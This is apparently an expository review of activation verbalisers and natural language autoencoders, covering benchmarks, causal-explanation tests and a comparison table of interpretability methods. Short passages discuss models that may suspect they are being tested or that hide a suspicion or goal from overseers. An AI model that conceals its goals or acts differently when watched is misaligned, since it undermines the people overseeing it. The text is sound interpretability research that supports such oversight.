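In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this possibility on earlier methods for putting activations into words. The usual benchmarks asked for simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. The control was a model that received the same questions and the text, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two methods answered 64% correctly, and so did the control. With a Ministral model, the method scored 61% and the control 68%. So good scores on these benchmarks don't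 show that a verbaliser has read anything from the activations beyond the text. In further experiments, where the verbaliser and the target model had different knowledge, the verbaliser often answered from its own knowledge instead of the target's.

Newer tools do somewhat better on a harder test of the same kind. Karvonen and colleagues taught several models facts about 100 invented people, then gave them only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle, which had never learned the facts, had to read the person's favourite food or sport from the activations. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models, compared with 5% for a version without the training, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. Since a name doesn't reveal these preferences, some of this information must have come from inside the model.

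In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that the descriptions depend on the activations. They combined activations arithmetically, in the style of "king minus man plus woman", and gave the result to the verbaliser. At the best position, the description contained the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word.

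Information in a model's activations can also be available to an outsider. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. Qwen was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. The descriptions therefore have a clear advantage over asking Qwen, because they contained information it couldn't report by itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the essay alone, so a weak model's activations may add little for someone who has access to a strong model.

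### Naming a state without explaining it

An accurate description of what an activation represents may still not explain why the model gave its answer. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the autoencoders' reconstruction loss can't distinguish a true account of what an activation does from a false one.

In one hypothetical example, a description makes two claims. The first is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second does not lower the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstructed activation.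 A description can therefore score well and still be wrong about what the model is doing.

In the rhyme experiment, editing the description changed what Claude wrote, which looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that this evidence comes from altering Claude and watching its output, which is a separate test from reconstruction. That seems right, and it means that anyone with an autoencoder can run such a test. They recommend editing the part of a description that makes a claim about the activation's role, reconstructing both versions, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies. They also want developers to report the two parts separately, to publish how often the checkable claims are false, and to provide stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm.

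Their objection is most serious for descriptions of the model suspecting that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that descriptions mention tests less often when the prompts look more realistic. The same pattern would appear if the activations represented only the typical format of a benchmark and the model had no belief about being tested. Nobody can observe such a belief to check the descriptions against it.

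### Can activations reveal a cause?

Researchers can test whether a description helps to identify the cause of an ordinary answer. Bazzani and Mossing did this with a planted hint. They gave Qwen3-8B sets of 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again, to see whether the square had caused the mistake or Qwen would have made it anyway. They collected 438 mistakes of each kind. A judge then read a description of Qwen's activation at the last square and estimated the probability that the hint had misled Qwen.

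The descriptions became more useful for this purpose during the first 100 rounds of training, but didn't improve further over the next 400. Bazzani and Mossing also built a new autoencoder that received activations from many layers and from earlier words. In a final phase of training, a judge rewarded it for accurate claims. It did better than the original on most of their tests, but not on this one.

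They suggest that the activation may not contain much more on the subject. This is plausible because, at the black square, Qwen can represent the fact that squares mark correct answers without representing what it would have answered if there had been no square. The second fact is about an event that never happened, and answering the question doesn't require it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, reached a similar result with thousands of natural cases instead of planted hints. They had one model search for surprising behaviour in another and investigate it by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually gives numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigating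 model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had evidently caused it.

Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether each of 1,294 such edits would change Gemma's behaviour. In one condition it read only the conversation. In others it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder, which is an older tool that breaks an activation into separate features with short labels. None of the three improved its predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings. They didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

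The descriptions usually included both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but not the connection between them. Among the edits that did change Gemma's behaviour, the autoencoder's output included a cause in only 0.6% of cases. Šekrst and Geld found the same gap by argument. The tools list what is represented in the model, but readers have to guess which item affected its behaviour.

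Karvonen and colleagues also tested how useful the tools are for suggesting explanations, rather than choosing between them. They took four of the autoencoder's published successes, including the replies in Russian, and described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving them any activations. When asked for five possible causes, the models included the published one in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The case about planning rhymes is weaker evidence, because Anthropic had published a similar finding in 2025 and the newer model's training data may have mentioned it. Guessing was also easier than the original discoveries, because somebody had already picked out each behaviour and described it well. Still, the results suggest that a strong model can often propose the right cause without access to activations.

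For a direct comparison with asking, the researchers in the same study trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both models improved a great deal, including on kinds of conversation that were not in the training data, and became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 was from reading the conversation. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. Qwen had predicted its own behaviour much better than Llama could in the earlier experiment with deleted hints, but that advantage disappeared when the behaviour was more varied.

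On this evidence, neither reading activations nor asking a trained model beats a capable outsider who reads the conversation carefully. The result covers only tools that read activations without changing anything, so it doesn't apply to circuit tracing, where researchers alter the network to test their account. Better tools might also identify causes that the current ones miss.

For most questions about a single answer, editing the prompt and running the model again is more reliable than any of these methods. A full investigation by Opus costs one or two dollars. The methods that read a model's internals matter most when no edit would settle the question, for example when a model may be hiding a suspicion or a goal, but people also have the least to check the results against in those cases.

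| Method | Access needed | Cost | Question answered | Independent check | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | A chat window | One more reply | What reasons does the model give? | Edit the input and run the model again | A sensible reason that omits the real influence |
| Feature attribution | The ability to run the model on edited inputs | Many runs per answer | How much did each part of the input matter? | Change the top-scoring parts, or compare a second tool | Misses influences spread across a text, such as tone |
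| Simple models | The whole model, which is short enough to read | Expert work in advance, then almost nothing | Which rule produced this output? | Apply the rule by hand | Can't handle free text; a readable rule may still be unfair |
| Circuit tracing | Weights and a trained stand-in for the model | Training the stand-in, then expert work on each prompt | By what steps did the network reach this answer? | Suppress or swap a feature in the original model | No clear account for most prompts |
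| Activation verbalisers | Activations and a trained verbaliser | Tens to hundreds of GPU-hours of training, then up to 500 tokens per activation | What does the model represent at this point? | Edit the description and steer the model with the difference | Invented details; almost never states a cause |
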